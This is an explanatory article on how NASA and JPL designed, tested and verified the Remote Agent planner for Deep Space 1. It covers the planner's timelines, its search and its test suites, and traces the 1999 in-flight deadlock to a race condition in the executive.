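# The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: how NASA verified an onboard planner, and why it deadlocked in flight in 1999

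## What was the Remote Agent, and what did NASA want to test?

The Remote Agent was an artificial intelligence (AI) system for controlling spacecraft. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed it in the second half of the 1990s. Between May 17 and 21, 1999, it commanded Deep Space 1, a probe millions of miles from Earth, for a total of about 35 hours in two periods. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes this test, the Remote Agent Experiment (RAX), as the first time AI software controlled an operational spacecraft.

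The Remote Agent had three main components. A planner turned goals into a timed plan, and an executive carried out the plan by sending commands and monitoring their effects. A diagnosis program, Livingstone, inferred the state of the hardware from sensor readings and suggested repairs. Less than a day into the test, the executive stopped partway through a plan because two of its concurrent activities were waiting for each other. Two years earlier, NASA researchers had found five errors, including one of the same kind, in a different part of the executive.

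The 1997 errors and the flight error were all in the executive, according to both *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, and *Remote Agent Experiment*, the development team's own account of the project, by Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000). Short accounts of the episode often mistakenly blame the planner, the component that made mission operators most uneasy. At the time, JPL's news release *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) mentioned only a timing error between two parts of the program.

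### From command sequences to goals

Engineers on the ground normally command a deep-space probe in great detail. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes the usual process. A team first settles on a mission plan, weighing competing science observations against each other. It then works out a time-ordered sequence of commands, some as small as opening a valve. Engineers often run the sequence on a simulation testbed and revise it if they dislike the predicted behavior. The antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network then transmit the whole sequence, which may contain dozens or hundreds of commands, and a program on board issues each command at its scheduled time.

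A spacecraft that works this way can do little when something unexpected happens. It communicates with Earth mainly during scheduled passes, and operators might not receive a distress signal sent between passes. Onboard fault protection can repair some failures. For the rest, it aborts the sequence and puts the spacecraft into safe mode, a minimal state that keeps it healthy for days or weeks while operators decide what to do. The mission loses the activities in that sequence.

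When a mission had to continue despite a failure, engineers designed a special response by hand. For Cassini's arrival at Saturn, they designed the flight software and a special command sequence together so that the spacecraft could switch to its backup engine and restart the maneuver after a failure. This solution applied only to that phase of the Cassini mission.

The Remote Agent's designers wanted a general system in which operators would send goals and software on board would work out the commands. Bernard and colleagues give the example of asking a spacecraft to photograph certain asteroids during the next week and to thrust 90% of the time. The goals for the experiment itself were similarly brief: an hour of navigation work every day, and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine. NASA hoped to save on operations staff and antenna time, and to let spacecraft react faster by not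 waiting for instructions from Earth. Pecheur notes that a radio signal can take up to 20 minutes to reach Mars.

Commanding by goals makes verification harder, however. People conventionally inspect a command sequence before it flies. When onboard software composes the sequence, perhaps in response to an unforeseen fault, the spacecraft may execute a combination of commands that no one has reviewed. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues link the technology's perceived risk to this ability to produce new, untested sequences. Bernard and colleagues reply that conventional fault protection and attitude control also act on the spacecraft's current state without direct orders, and that engineers gain confidence in them through testing. The comparison is fair, but the Remote Agent has a far larger range of possible behaviors, and they acknowledge that testing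 every situation would require an unmanageable number of cases.

### A spacecraft for testing risky technology

NASA launched Deep Space 1 on October 24, 1998, as the first mission of its New Millennium program. The program tested new technologies in space so that later science missions would not bear the cost and risk of using them first. Deep Space 1 carried 12 of them, including an ion engine, a solar array with lenses that concentrate sunlight, and an autonomous navigation system.

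According to the mission overview in JPL's *Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Reports* (2000), a technology that was not high-risk did not need a test flight, and a failure could still be a valuable result if engineers diagnosed it. For complete mission success, the project had to demonstrate and measure five named technologies in flight, plus any three of six others. The Remote Agent was one of the six, so Deep Space 1 could have fully met its success criteria without it.

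The Remote Agent was originally meant to have a larger role. In October 1995, a prototype flew a simulated version of Cassini's arrival at Saturn and replanned successfully after various failures. NASA then selected the Remote Agent as part of Deep Space 1's control software. In March 1997, the project rebuilt that software on code from the Mars Pathfinder mission and reduced the Remote Agent to an experiment of at most six days. From then on, conventional flight software ran the spacecraft. The Remote Agent sent commands to that software, and either the software or ground controllers could shut the Remote Agent off.

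### How a goal became commands

Deep Space 1 worked out its position by photographing asteroids. Its navigation program, AutoNav, stored the orbits of "beacon" asteroids and measured where each appeared against the stars. An hour of navigation work each day was one of the goals in the mission profile, a long-range list that operators could edit by radio. A small additional component, the mission manager, stored this list on board.

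The mission manager selected the goals for the next planning period, typically several days, and passed them to the planner along with the state the executive expected the spacecraft to be in. The planner's rules for Deep Space 1 required pictures of beacon asteroids for navigation, so the planner queried AutoNav for suitable asteroids. For each one, it added a task to take a series of images with the camera, MICAS. Another rule required the camera to point at the asteroid throughout, so the planner added a turn if the spacecraft would otherwise be facing elsewhere.

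The planner searched for a plan that satisfied all its rules, then produced it as a set of parallel timelines, such as one for the camera and another for the direction the spacecraft pointed. Each timeline was a sequence of tokens, which are activities or states that hold over an interval, such as a turn or a period of steady pointing. Constraints linked tokens on different timelines. For example, a picture-taking token had to fall within a steady-pointing token.

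The executive then started each token when its conditions held and broke it into smaller steps. For example, it split the task of taking navigation images into individual snapshots and checked that the camera stayed on. It sent the resulting commands one at a time to the flight software, which operated the hardware.

Livingstone tracked these commands and predicted the sensor readings that should follow. If the executive switched the camera on and the current sensor's reading differed from the prediction, Livingstone would infer the most likely fault and propose a remedy, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. If the remedy worked, the plan could continue. If every remedy failed, the executive would discard the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and request a new plan that allowed for the broken camera. With conventional software, a fault in a less critical phase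 of a mission usually had to wait for the operations team on the ground.

### Engines and domain models

Each component combined an engine with a domain model. The engine is a general program that reasons or runs plans, and it can stay the same from mission to mission. The domain model describes one spacecraft and its rules, so engineers have to write a new one for every mission.

The planner's engine was a search program, and its domain model for Deep Space 1 contained rules such as a ban on taking pictures during thrust. Livingstone's engine looked for the most likely combination of component states that fitted the sensor readings. Its domain model described a power switch, for instance, as having seven possible modes, including on, off, stuck on and stuck off. The executive's engine was general code for running many tasks at once, and its mission-specific part was a collection of procedures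 for carrying out each activity. The team wrote both parts in the Execution Support Language (ESL), which extends the programming language Lisp.

Conventional projects also have flight rules, but engineers use them at best to check command sequences that people have already written. The Remote Agent used its domain models to generate the commands.

The split between engines and domain models also affects verification, because a later mission would have to validate its own models but could reuse the engines unchanged. Bernard and colleagues therefore argue that expensive checking of an engine is worthwhile, since many missions share the benefit, although they would also share any undetected error. The flight deadlock was caused by an error in an engine, so correcting the models of Deep Space 1 would not have removed it.

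### Threads, deadlocks and model checking

The executive had to do several things at once, such as keeping the spacecraft pointed in one direction while running the camera. Its developers therefore divided it into threads, which are sequences of instructions that run concurrently. Pell and colleagues describe one thread for each timeline in the plan. Threads have to coordinate, and often one thread sleeps until another signals that something has happened.

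A small hotel with a single night clerk shows how this can go wrong. The clerk looks at the front desk, sees no one, and walks down a corridor to lie down in a back room, relying on the desk bell. This works on almost every night, because the clerk sees any guest who arrives before the look, and the bell wakes the clerk if a guest arrives after the clerk has lain down. But a guest may also arrive while the clerk is in the corridor, out of earshot. If that guest rings once and then waits for the clerk, while the clerk lies down and waits for the bell, both will wait indefinitely.

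The routine has a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which the clerk and the guest take their steps. At the end, the two are in a deadlock, each unable to go on until the other does. A critical section, which is a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt, would prevent this. In the hotel, the clerk could bolt the street door before looking at the desk and unbolt it, with a switch by the bed, only after lying down. A late guest would then wait outside for a moment, and the clerk would hear the bell. The executive on Deep Space 1 lacked a critical section at one point where it needed one.

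Ordinary testing is badly suited to finding these flaws. Pecheur explains that concurrent software can react differently to the same inputs because its threads run in a different order, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. A flaw that appears only when an event happens within a few seconds can stay hidden through long periods of testing.

Model checking searches systematically through the possible orders of steps. A model checker starts from the initial state of a simplified description of the program and follows every possible next step, recording the states it has visited. If it reaches a state that violates a requirement, such as a ban on deadlocks, it reports the exact steps that led there. The search would finish almost immediately for the clerk and the guest. In real software, the number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system, so someone must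 first reduce the program to a small model, and the search can miss errors in the details left out.

"Model" has a second meaning here, and Pecheur warns readers not to confuse the two. A domain model describes the spacecraft, and the Remote Agent reasoned over it in flight. The model in model checking is a simplified version of the software, and only the people verifying the software use it.

### Objectives and cost

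The Deep Space 1 project required formal validation objectives for every technology on board. Nayak and colleagues list the Remote Agent's objectives by component.

| Component | What it had to demonstrate |
|---|---|
| Planner | Generate plans on board; reject low-priority goals that it could not achieve; replan after a failure; produce plans that follow each other without a break; accept changes to the goals from the ground |
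| Executive | Accept low-level commands; start planning on board; execute plans from the ground and from the onboard planner; recognize and respond to the failure of a plan; maintain required conditions despite faults |
| Livingstone | Confirm that commands had taken effect; detect and isolate failures and recover from them; accept corrections from the ground to its estimate of the spacecraft's state |

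The Remote Agent could demonstrate all of these abilities by using them in flight, with simulated faults where the team could not count on real ones. The list did not include correct behavior under every possible timing of the executive's threads. A flight could therefore meet every item while the code still contained a race condition, as happened on Deep Space 1.

The team also wanted to show that operators could choose how much autonomy to allow, from a script of low-level commands to full onboard planning, and that AI software written in Lisp could work with flight software written in C. Another aim was to produce a first plan for developing and testing such software. Nayak and colleagues give equal weight to lowering the risk for later missions and familiarizing spacecraft engineers with the approach.

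Bernard and colleagues put the total development cost at $8 million. The 1995 prototype cost $500,000, and the work done while the Remote Agent was to be part of the spacecraft's main control software cost $4.5 million. The experiment itself, from April 1997 to June 1999, cost $3 million.

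## How did the onboard planner build a plan?

The planner started from two short goals, daily navigation and up to 12 hours of thrust, and had to produce a schedule that the executive could run without changes. *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth* (Muscettola, 2000) describes the program as the first automatic planner to operate in interplanetary space.

### Timelines, tokens and compatibilities

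The model of Deep Space 1 had 18 timelines, each tracking one aspect of the spacecraft that could change, such as its attitude (its orientation in space). Seven were executable, meaning the executive carried out their tokens. Six held goals from the ground or from other onboard programs. Two held the expected health of the camera and the attitude control system, and the planner used the remaining three only for its own bookkeeping.

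Classical planning programs distinguish actions, such as a turn, from the states they change, such as "pointing at Earth". The Remote Agent's planner represented both as tokens. *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris and colleagues, 2000) argues that the distinction helps little on a spacecraft. Thrusting, for example, can be treated equally well as an action that requires a certain attitude or as a state that implies it. States also last for a time and use up resources, and the executive may have to work to maintain them.

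Formally, a token is a tuple ⟨*v*, *P*(*x*), *s*, *e*⟩. Here *v* is the timeline, *P* is the activity or state, and *x* is its parameters, such as the origin and target of a turn. The start time *s* cannot be later than the end time *e*. During planning, each of these can have a range of possible values.

For each kind of token, the domain model had a rule called a compatibility. It lists the other tokens that a plan must contain if it contains this one, and it fixes how their times must relate. Three relations matter for the example below:

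- Token A is *met by* token B if B ends at the moment A starts (*e*<sub>B</sub> = *s*<sub>A</sub>).
- Token A *meets* token B if A ends at the moment B starts (*e*<sub>A</sub> = *s*<sub>B</sub>).
- Token A is *contained by* token B if B starts no later than A and ends no earlier (*s*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *s*<sub>A</sub> and *e*<sub>A</sub> ≤ *e*<sub>B</sub>).

A compatibility can also require two tokens to share a parameter, or offer alternatives when the plan needs to satisfy only one. Every compatibility specifies what may come directly before and after its token on the same timeline, so a finished timeline has no gaps.

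### Building a plan around one thrust goal

Bernard and colleagues illustrate these rules with the ion engine. The engine must be in standby immediately before and after it thrusts. The spacecraft must point constantly along the thrust heading for the whole thrust, and thrusting requires 2,416 watts of power.

Suppose that the spacecraft begins with its antenna toward Earth and its engine in standby, and that the only goal is a period of thrust along some heading B. The planner could then proceed as follows:

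1. It puts a thrust token on the engine timeline. The token's compatibility creates new requirements, or subgoals.
2. The engine is already in standby, so the planner uses the existing standby token and ties its end to the start of the thrust. It adds a second standby token after the thrust.
3. The attitude timeline contains only constant pointing at Earth, which is the wrong direction. The planner adds a token for constant pointing at B and constrains it to contain the thrust.
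4. Constant pointing has a compatibility of its own, with a permitted turn immediately before it and another immediately after it. The planner adds a turn to B and a turn away from B.
5. Every turn must begin and end in constant pointing. The existing Earth token serves as the origin of the turn to B. The turn away from B needs a destination, and with nothing else to do the spacecraft can go back to pointing at Earth, which takes one more token.
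6. The planner adds 2,416 watts to the power in use during the thrust and checks the total against the available supply.

The result is a small piece of plan in which one thrust goal has brought in five further tokens:

| Timeline | Before | Turn out | Thrust period | Turn back | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Point at Earth | Turn from Earth to B | Point at B | Turn from B to Earth | Point at Earth |
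| Engine | Standby | Standby | Standby, thrust, standby | Standby | Standby |

Pointing and turns require each other, so the chain of requirements could in principle go on forever. It stops at the edges of the planning period because the planner ignores whatever should come before the first token on a timeline or after the last.

The flown model was more detailed than this example, with separate tokens for starting up the engine and shutting it down, for instance. Operators supplied a forecast of the available power as part of the mission profile, and the model accepted values up to 2,500 watts. A thrust that drew 2,416 watts therefore left little power for other activities, and the planner had to account for that when scheduling them.

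The limit on total thrust was harder to handle because it applies to the whole plan, while the planner's search rules could use only local information, such as the parameters of a single token. The team added a timeline that kept a running total. In an example from Jónsson and colleagues, the limit is 100 units and the plan already contains two thrusts of 40, so the next thrust can last at most 20.

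### The search

A real plan contained many such fragments that needed time on the same timelines. The planner kept its unfinished plan in a database, along with a list of "flaws" it still had to resolve. A flaw could be a variable without a definite value, a token not yet placed on a timeline, an unmade choice between alternatives in a compatibility, or a subgoal that no token yet satisfied.

At each step, the planner picked a flaw and a way to resolve it. To resolve an unsatisfied subgoal, for example, it could connect the subgoal to an existing token or add a new token. It then worked out the consequences by constraint propagation, which removes values that can no longer be part of any solution. If a turn now had to end by noon, propagation would rule out start times too late to meet that deadline. If a variable had no values left, the plan had reached a dead end.

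The planner then undid its most recent choice and tried the next alternative, going further back only when it had run out of alternatives there. This method, called chronological backtracking, is simple. But after an early mistake, the search may try a great many combinations of later, irrelevant choices before it gets back to the one that caused the trouble, a problem engineers call thrashing.

To limit backtracking, the team wrote heuristics, or rules about which flaw to resolve first and which resolution to try first. One heuristic covered the camera, which had to spend time turning on before it could be ready. If a "ready" token lacked its "turning on" token, the planner first tried to add one in the earliest possible gap. If that failed, it tried to connect the "ready" token to an existing "turning on" token, and as a last resort it deferred the requirement to a time outside the planning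 period. The planner returned the first plan it found and did not look for a better one.

Jónsson and colleagues prove that the basic procedure is complete, meaning that it can find a plan if one exists. But it could not generate the plans needed for the flight without heuristics to speed it up, and some of those heuristics discarded alternatives altogether. The flown planner was therefore not guaranteed to find a plan even if one existed, so its failure to return one did not prove that the goals were impossible.

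The planner got some information that was not in its model from outside programs, which the team called planning experts. The duration of a turn depends on its start time and its two end points, and the attitude control software could already predict it. The planner queried that software for how long each turn would take and whether it was permitted. The navigation software supplied the thrust profile and the total thrust time.

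The planner could schedule navigation pictures only after it had developed the plan far enough to know when there would be time for them. A search rule then called the navigation software, which added tokens for the asteroid pictures to the database without placing them on a timeline. The planner normally scheduled the higher-priority pictures first and rejected the rest once the available time was filled.

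All of this ran on a very slow processor, 20 MHz according to Nayak and colleagues and 25 MHz according to Jónsson and colleagues. Bernard and colleagues report that the Remote Agent used 20% of the processor when the planner was idle and 45% when it was running, so planning used about a quarter. Each plan in the experiment took 50 to 90 minutes to generate. Jónsson and colleagues describe a plan with 154 tokens, 288 variables and 232 constraints, which took 649 search steps. With perfect choices, the planner would have needed about 64% as many steps, so the heuristics were guiding it fairly well.

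### Why the times stayed flexible

In a finished plan, every variable had a single value except the start and end times of tokens, which could remain ranges. For example, a spacecraft that is free from 10:00 might have to thrust for four hours and then be pointing at an asteroid by 15:00. The turn to the thrust heading takes 20 minutes, and the turn to the asteroid takes 25. The thrust has to start by 10:35 and end by 14:35, so the first turn can begin at any time from 10:00 to 10:15.

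If the executive has to reset a device first and the turn starts ten minutes late, the plan still works. The executive updates the later times, and the thrust now has to start between 10:30 and 10:35. A plan with the turn fixed at 10:00 would have failed because of this minor delay. Bernard and colleagues note that small repairs during a task depended on this slack.

The undecided part of such a plan is a "simple temporal network", a set of time points with a minimum and a maximum for the difference between certain pairs of them: *l* ≤ *t*<sub>j</sub> − *t*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *u*. Propagating these limits through the network can quickly establish whether it has a solution, and the executive could repeat the calculation as events came in.

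If the planner had left more than the times open, the executive would have had even more freedom, but it might then have had to do the planner's work. Jónsson and colleagues observe that deciding whether a loosely specified plan can still run may be as hard as planning itself. The executive did choose the detailed procedures for each task during execution.

### Planning again after a failure

When all went well, the planner prepared the next plan while the current one was still running, and the new plan began where the old one ended. Planning was itself an activity on one of the timelines, so the planner could reserve time for it.

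After a failure that the executive could not repair, the spacecraft waited for a new plan in a standby state the team called "RA standby". The flight software did not treat this state as a fault, so it did not trigger the software's own fault protection. The spacecraft could stay idle indefinitely without harm, according to *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000).

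The new plan would start at the current time plus an allowance for planning, typically one to four hours. The planner ran its usual search on the remaining goals. It needed no special method for faults, because the initial state sent by the executive included any broken device. In one scenario the team prepared, the camera's power switch stuck on, and the new plan left the camera on. Muscettola reports that in some fault scenarios the new plans still achieved the original goals with the spacecraft's reduced capabilities.

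As a result, the spacecraft went an hour or more without thrusting or taking pictures. This matters little when cruising between planets, but it would be a serious drawback during a maneuver that cannot wait, such as entering orbit.

### What engineers could read in a plan, and what they could not

The team wrote the compatibilities in the Domain Description Language. Bernard and colleagues argue that this made the rules substantially easier for mission engineers to understand and verify than in conventional flight software, which mixes such rules with control code. The thrust rule supports their claim, since a propulsion engineer could check it without knowing anything about search algorithms. The model was also small. The team's counts for each subsystem add up to 48 compatibilities.

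The separation was less clean in practice. Jónsson and colleagues found that some rules were logically correct but made the search very slow, so the team added variables to the domain model solely to steer the planner, which made the model more fragile. Goals were short but also hard to write. Bernard and colleagues call constructing the mission profile a "black art" that only one or two people on the team could perform.

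Plans were also readable. A ground display showed the tokens along their timelines and marked which ones were running, complete or overdue. Unlike a list of timed commands, a plan linked activities to the reasons for them. An engineer who wondered why the spacecraft was about to turn could trace the turn to a period of constant pointing, the pointing to a thrust, and the thrust to a request from the navigation software.

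The team plotted the planner's search depth against the number of steps it had taken. A steady diagonal meant that the planner was making progress, and repeated returns to the same depth meant that it was backtracking. The team also ran an identical planner on the ground to predict what the one on board would do. The accuracy of that prediction depended on how closely the two planners' inputs matched, and on the day of the flight they did not match exactly.

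None of this could show that the rules were complete. If the model lacked the ban on taking pictures during thrust, a plan that did both at once would still pass a check against the model. The testers therefore wrote a separate set of requirements and had spacecraft experts review them in English. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that those requirements could also have gaps, and they consider it almost certainly undecidable in general whether a model guarantees that every plan will meet its requirements. Rules that look right individually can also interact badly. Bernard and colleagues attribute some of their difficulties to parts of the model that may have rested on conflicting, unstated assumptions.

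Reading the rules also gave little idea of how long the search would take. The number of possible plans grows exponentially, and Smith and colleagues write that there will always be some inputs for which a plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time. When the team compressed its main scenario from six days to two, the types of goal stayed the same, but the spare time between activities disappeared. The planner had to backtrack more, and in testing it failed to finish in time in new cases.

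The plan also contained no information about whether the code that would run it was sound. Jónsson and colleagues define a plan as valid only if a particular executive can recognize it as executable. This definition assumes that the executive works as designed. No token or compatibility described how the executive's threads signaled to one another. When the executive deadlocked in flight, the plan correctly called for the ion engine to stop thrusting, but the executive did not send the command.

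## How was the planner tested and checked before flight?

The planner's plans went straight to the executive without review on the ground, so any checking had to happen before flight. Smith and colleagues, who tested the planner, write that it could fail either by producing no plan within the time limit or by producing an incorrect one. They call a plan correct if it commands the spacecraft in a way that meets the project's requirements.

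The testers could not prove in general that the domain model allows only correct plans, so they ran the planner on selected inputs and examined the results. Such a proof would also not have shown that the planner would finish within its time limit, because that depends on the search. The testers aimed to show that the planner would finish in time for all of the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the rest.

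### A ladder of testbeds

The most realistic testbeds for the planner connected a flight computer to spare spacecraft hardware. These testbeds were in heavy demand, hard to configure correctly and unable to run faster than real time. On one of them, the Hotbench, the team ran only ten tests in four weeks, according to Bernard and colleagues. The team therefore ran most of its tests on cheaper machines and used the realistic testbeds for only a few scenarios.

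| Testbed | Processor | What surrounded the software | Speed relative to flight processor | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | SPARC | The team's own simple simulators | 35:1 | 269 planner tests, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed | PowerPC | The team's own simple simulators | 7:1 | More than 300 tests of all components, repeated for six releases |
| Radbed | Flight type | The team's own simple simulators | 1:1 | Shared the Babybed's tests |
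| Papabed | Flight type | Deep Space 1's official simulators | 1:1 | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | Flight type | Spare flight hardware and official simulators | 1:1 | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Deep Space 1 Testbed | Flight type | Spare flight hardware and official simulators | 1:1 | 2, on the final release |

This approach works only if results from a simple testbed also hold on a realistic one. The team had good reason to expect this, because the Remote Agent used the same interfaces to communicate with the flight software on every testbed and could receive the same range of replies. The testbeds differed only in how realistic those replies were.

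The planner was especially easy to test on workstations because it worked like a batch program and made almost no use of real-time services. A workstation ran 35 times as fast as the flight processor, so it could finish in two minutes a search that would take 70 minutes on board. The team also ran 54 planner tests on the Babybed and Radbed, some of them repeats from the workstations. The tests confirmed that the planner behaved the same there as on the workstations and ran fast enough.

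The simple simulators could skip idle time, which let the team run a six-day scenario in less than an hour. This helped less with the planner, because it spent its time computing rather than waiting.

The sources give different totals for the bugs found in this work. Nayak and colleagues report more than 800 in six months of testing on the Babybed and Radbed. Bernard and colleagues count 580 formal problem reports over two years, of which 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive and 85 Livingstone. Part of the difference probably comes from developers fixing bugs without filing a report, which Nayak and colleagues describe as common during integration.

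### Choosing a few hundred tests

The planner's inputs included the goals, the spacecraft's initial state, the plan's start time and the predicted duration of each turn. Its search also made some choices at random, so the plan it produced could depend on the seed of the random number generator. Smith and colleagues described the inputs and the seed with 20 parameters and picked a few values for each, such as six turn durations between 30 seconds and 20 minutes. These values allow about 30 billion combinations, although operational rules excluded some.

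The testers used a method called all-pairs testing, which covers every pair of parameter values at least once. A small example has three parameters with two values each. There are eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Camera switch | Camera health | Initial attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Healthy | Toward Earth |
| 2 | Off | Faulty | Toward an asteroid |
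| 3 | Ready | Healthy | Toward an asteroid |
| 4 | Ready | Faulty | Toward Earth |

Any two columns of this table contain all four combinations of their values. A bug that occurs whenever the camera is off and healthy will therefore show up in test 1. But if the bug occurs only when the spacecraft is also pointing toward an asteroid, all four tests will miss it.

The saving becomes very large with more parameters, because the number of tests grows only logarithmically. Smith and colleagues note that a few hundred tests can cover a system with 80 or more parameters.

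Failures in all-pairs tests are hard to diagnose because each test differs from the normal scenario in several ways at once. The testers therefore added a second set, called all-values, which started from a baseline known to produce a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time. If the baseline in the small example is a ready, healthy camera with the spacecraft pointing toward Earth, the other tests would switch the camera off, make it faulty, or point the spacecraft toward an asteroid. A failure in one of these tests must come from the single change. For *n* parameters, where parameter *i* has *v*<sub>i</sub> values, the set contains 1 + Σ(*v*<sub>i</sub> − 1) tests.

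The sources also disagree about the size of the suite. Smith and colleagues list 126 all-pairs tests, 119 all-values tests and 22 tests of the planner's interfaces. These add up to 267, but they give the total as 289, possibly because they counted the 22 interface tests twice. Bernard and colleagues give 269, the figure in the table above, and Nayak and colleagues mention about 200 variations of the planner's initial state and goals.

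### What the tests found

Smith and colleagues sorted the planner's defects by type and by the tests that revealed them:

| Type of defect | All-values tests | Only all-pairs tests | Both sets together | Other means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 32 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 42 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 28 | 24 |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 27 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 129 | 64 |

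The "other means" were the interface tests and chance discoveries during development. The two main sets found 88% of the defects that led to a missing or incorrect plan, but only half of those in the interfaces and the engine.

Changing one parameter at a time exposed most of the defects. Changing two together accounted for 12 of the 32 defects in which the planner ran out of time, but only 5 of the 42 in which it produced an incorrect plan. The testers suggest that a search often runs out of time because several constraints interact, which a single unusual value is less likely to cause.

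These percentages cover only known defects. The tests gave the flight managers enough confidence to approve the experiment, but Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of the planner's reliability. The classification of defects is also uncertain. About 30% of the defects in the table were in the engine, whereas Bernard and colleagues attribute less than 10% of the planner's problem reports to the engine and about 45% to the domain model. The two groups probably used different definitions of engine and model defects.

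Staff time limited the number of tests far more than computer time did. A full round of testing took 5.6 work-weeks, only 0.1 of which went to running the tests. About half of the effort went into updating and debugging the tests after changes to the domain model or the interfaces, which developers sometimes made without notice. An outdated input file could make a test wrongly fail or wrongly pass.

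To keep the work manageable, the testers concentrated on variations of the scenarios they expected to fly. This gave them high confidence that the planner could handle goals close to those scenarios, but very little confidence about others. They later estimated that a suite covering the full range of goals would need 140 parameters. With three values for each, all-pairs testing would take 175 cases, so broader coverage was feasible. However, someone would first have had to write a program to filter out impossible combinations of goals, because failing on those would not indicate a fault in the planner.

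### Checking a plan against the rules

A test oracle is a program that decides whether a test's output is correct. The oracle for the time limit only had to check whether a plan had appeared. Judging whether a plan was correct was harder. In *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, Feather and Smith (1999) describe the plan checker they built at JPL to do this. It loaded a finished plan into a database and used queries to check it against the planner's rules.

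One of their examples concerns the schedule for the ion engine. Every idle segment had to have a thrust segment immediately before it and another immediately after it. The checker treated these as two separate queries, so that an error report could point to the half that had failed. In logical notation, the query about the following segment is roughly:

∀*x* [Idle(*x*) → ∃*y* (Thrust(*y*) ∧ meets(*x*, *y*))]

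For every idle segment *x*, the plan must contain a thrust segment *y* that starts at the moment *x* ends.

The planner had more than 200 such constraints. Feather and Smith counted each lowest-level clause separately, which is presumably why their figure is much higher than the team's own count of 48 compatibilities. The constraints kept changing and would have been tedious to translate by hand, so Feather and Smith wrote a program to translate them. They could rerun it whenever the domain model changed. The checker took about two minutes for a typical plan, and they used it on thousands of test cases.

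Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because the planner may have to undo many choices before it succeeds, while the checker only examines the finished plan. In a plan with 154 tokens, like the one Jónsson and colleagues describe, checking a rule that relates two tokens takes at most 154 × 154 = 23,716 comparisons. The checker can therefore be fairly simple, and since it does not share the planner's search code, a bug in that code is unlikely to affect both.

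The planning experts wanted more detail than "passed" or "failed", so the checker gave a justification for each constraint that a plan satisfied, such as the thrust segment that followed each idle segment. It reported separately on constraints that a plan satisfied only because they never applied. For instance, a plan without thrust satisfies every rule about what must happen during thrust. The checker also noted conditions that the next plan would have to meet because they extended past the end of the planning period.

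Each plan also included the planner's record of which constraints had led to which activities. The checker compared this record with the constraints it had found to be relevant. A mismatch could mean that the planner had reached a valid plan for the wrong reasons, or that the checker had overlooked something. Feather also planted errors in real plans to see whether the checker would catch them.

All of these automatic queries came from the planner's own rules, so they could detect plans that broke a rule but not errors in the rules themselves. For example, if an engineer had entered the power needed for thrust as 2,146 watts instead of 2,416, the planner would have reserved too little power, and the checker would have confirmed that the plan provided the required 2,146 watts.

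Handwritten queries provided some protection. The planner's language allowed only certain forms of constraint, so the modelers sometimes had to split one fairly obvious requirement into several smaller rules. The database language was more flexible, and Smith could often write the original requirement as a single query. If the modelers had split it incorrectly, a plan might satisfy all the smaller rules and still fail the query. The testers also wrote queries for the separate requirements that spacecraft experts had reviewed. Even so, a false belief about the spacecraft could end up in both the rule and the query.

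JPL's formal methods group applied the same database technique to the messages that the Remote Agent's components exchanged during tests. Pecheur reports that each query took about two minutes for some 60 logs, and that all the logs met the requirements. That result covers the whole Remote Agent, but only the runs that the group had recorded.

### When the planner ran out of time

By the end of 1998, the team had filed 211 problem reports about the planner, most of them from the formal tests. In early 1999, 22 more problems emerged outside those tests. Nayak and colleagues write that in the vast majority of these, the planner was operating correctly but could not find a plan in time because its search was thrashing. They considered this particularly serious because it could easily happen in flight after a fault, when the spacecraft would need a new plan.

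Every fix meant more testing, so a board of senior team members now had to approve each one. The board received 66 change requests, 22 of them for problems with the planner. It rejected 18 of the 66, including six of the last ten. When it rejected a fix, the team usually tried to avoid the bug by restricting the scenario and other inputs.

The formal tests had missed these problems partly because of a wrong assumption about turns. The longest turn in the tests took 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. The test generator also did not use the structure of the domain model. One problem depended on three continuous parameters: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation window, and the duration of the turn from the thrust direction to the first asteroid.

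Suppose the engine takes 30 minutes to start and the turn takes 40. There is plenty of time to thrust first if the navigation window opens in five hours, but not if it opens in 50 minutes. The difficult cases are around 70 minutes, where a small change in any of the three values can decide whether the activities fit. All-pairs testing could hit such a combination only by luck, since none of the values is unusual by itself or as part of a pair. The developers found the real problem by chance during integration. Smith and colleagues point out that an equation relating the three parameters would have shown exactly which values to test.

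The sources differ on whether the switch from the six-day scenario to the two-day one exposed new problems in the planner. Smith and colleagues write that the new goals fortunately exposed no new bugs, as there would have been little time to fix them. Later in the same paper, they say that the tighter schedule caused new failures to find a plan in time. Nayak and colleagues write that the switch revealed additional brittleness in the planner's search. These accounts are compatible if "bug" means only an error in the code or the rules, and not a correct search that takes too long. The effect on the spacecraft is the same, though, because it would remain in standby without a plan.

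It was too late to rebuild the whole test suite around the two-day scenario, so the team concentrated on the variation it considered most important, which was when the planner might have to replan after a failure. The team designed the scenario to avoid the known harmful interactions between constraints no matter when a replan occurred, then tested whether this had worked.

A replan could start at any second of the two days, which gives 172,800 possible start times. But starting slightly later usually shifts only some of the plan's times and leaves its structure unchanged. The engineers used their knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 boundary times at which the structure would change, for example because an activity no longer fitted. They then ran 88 tests with start times at, near or between these boundaries.

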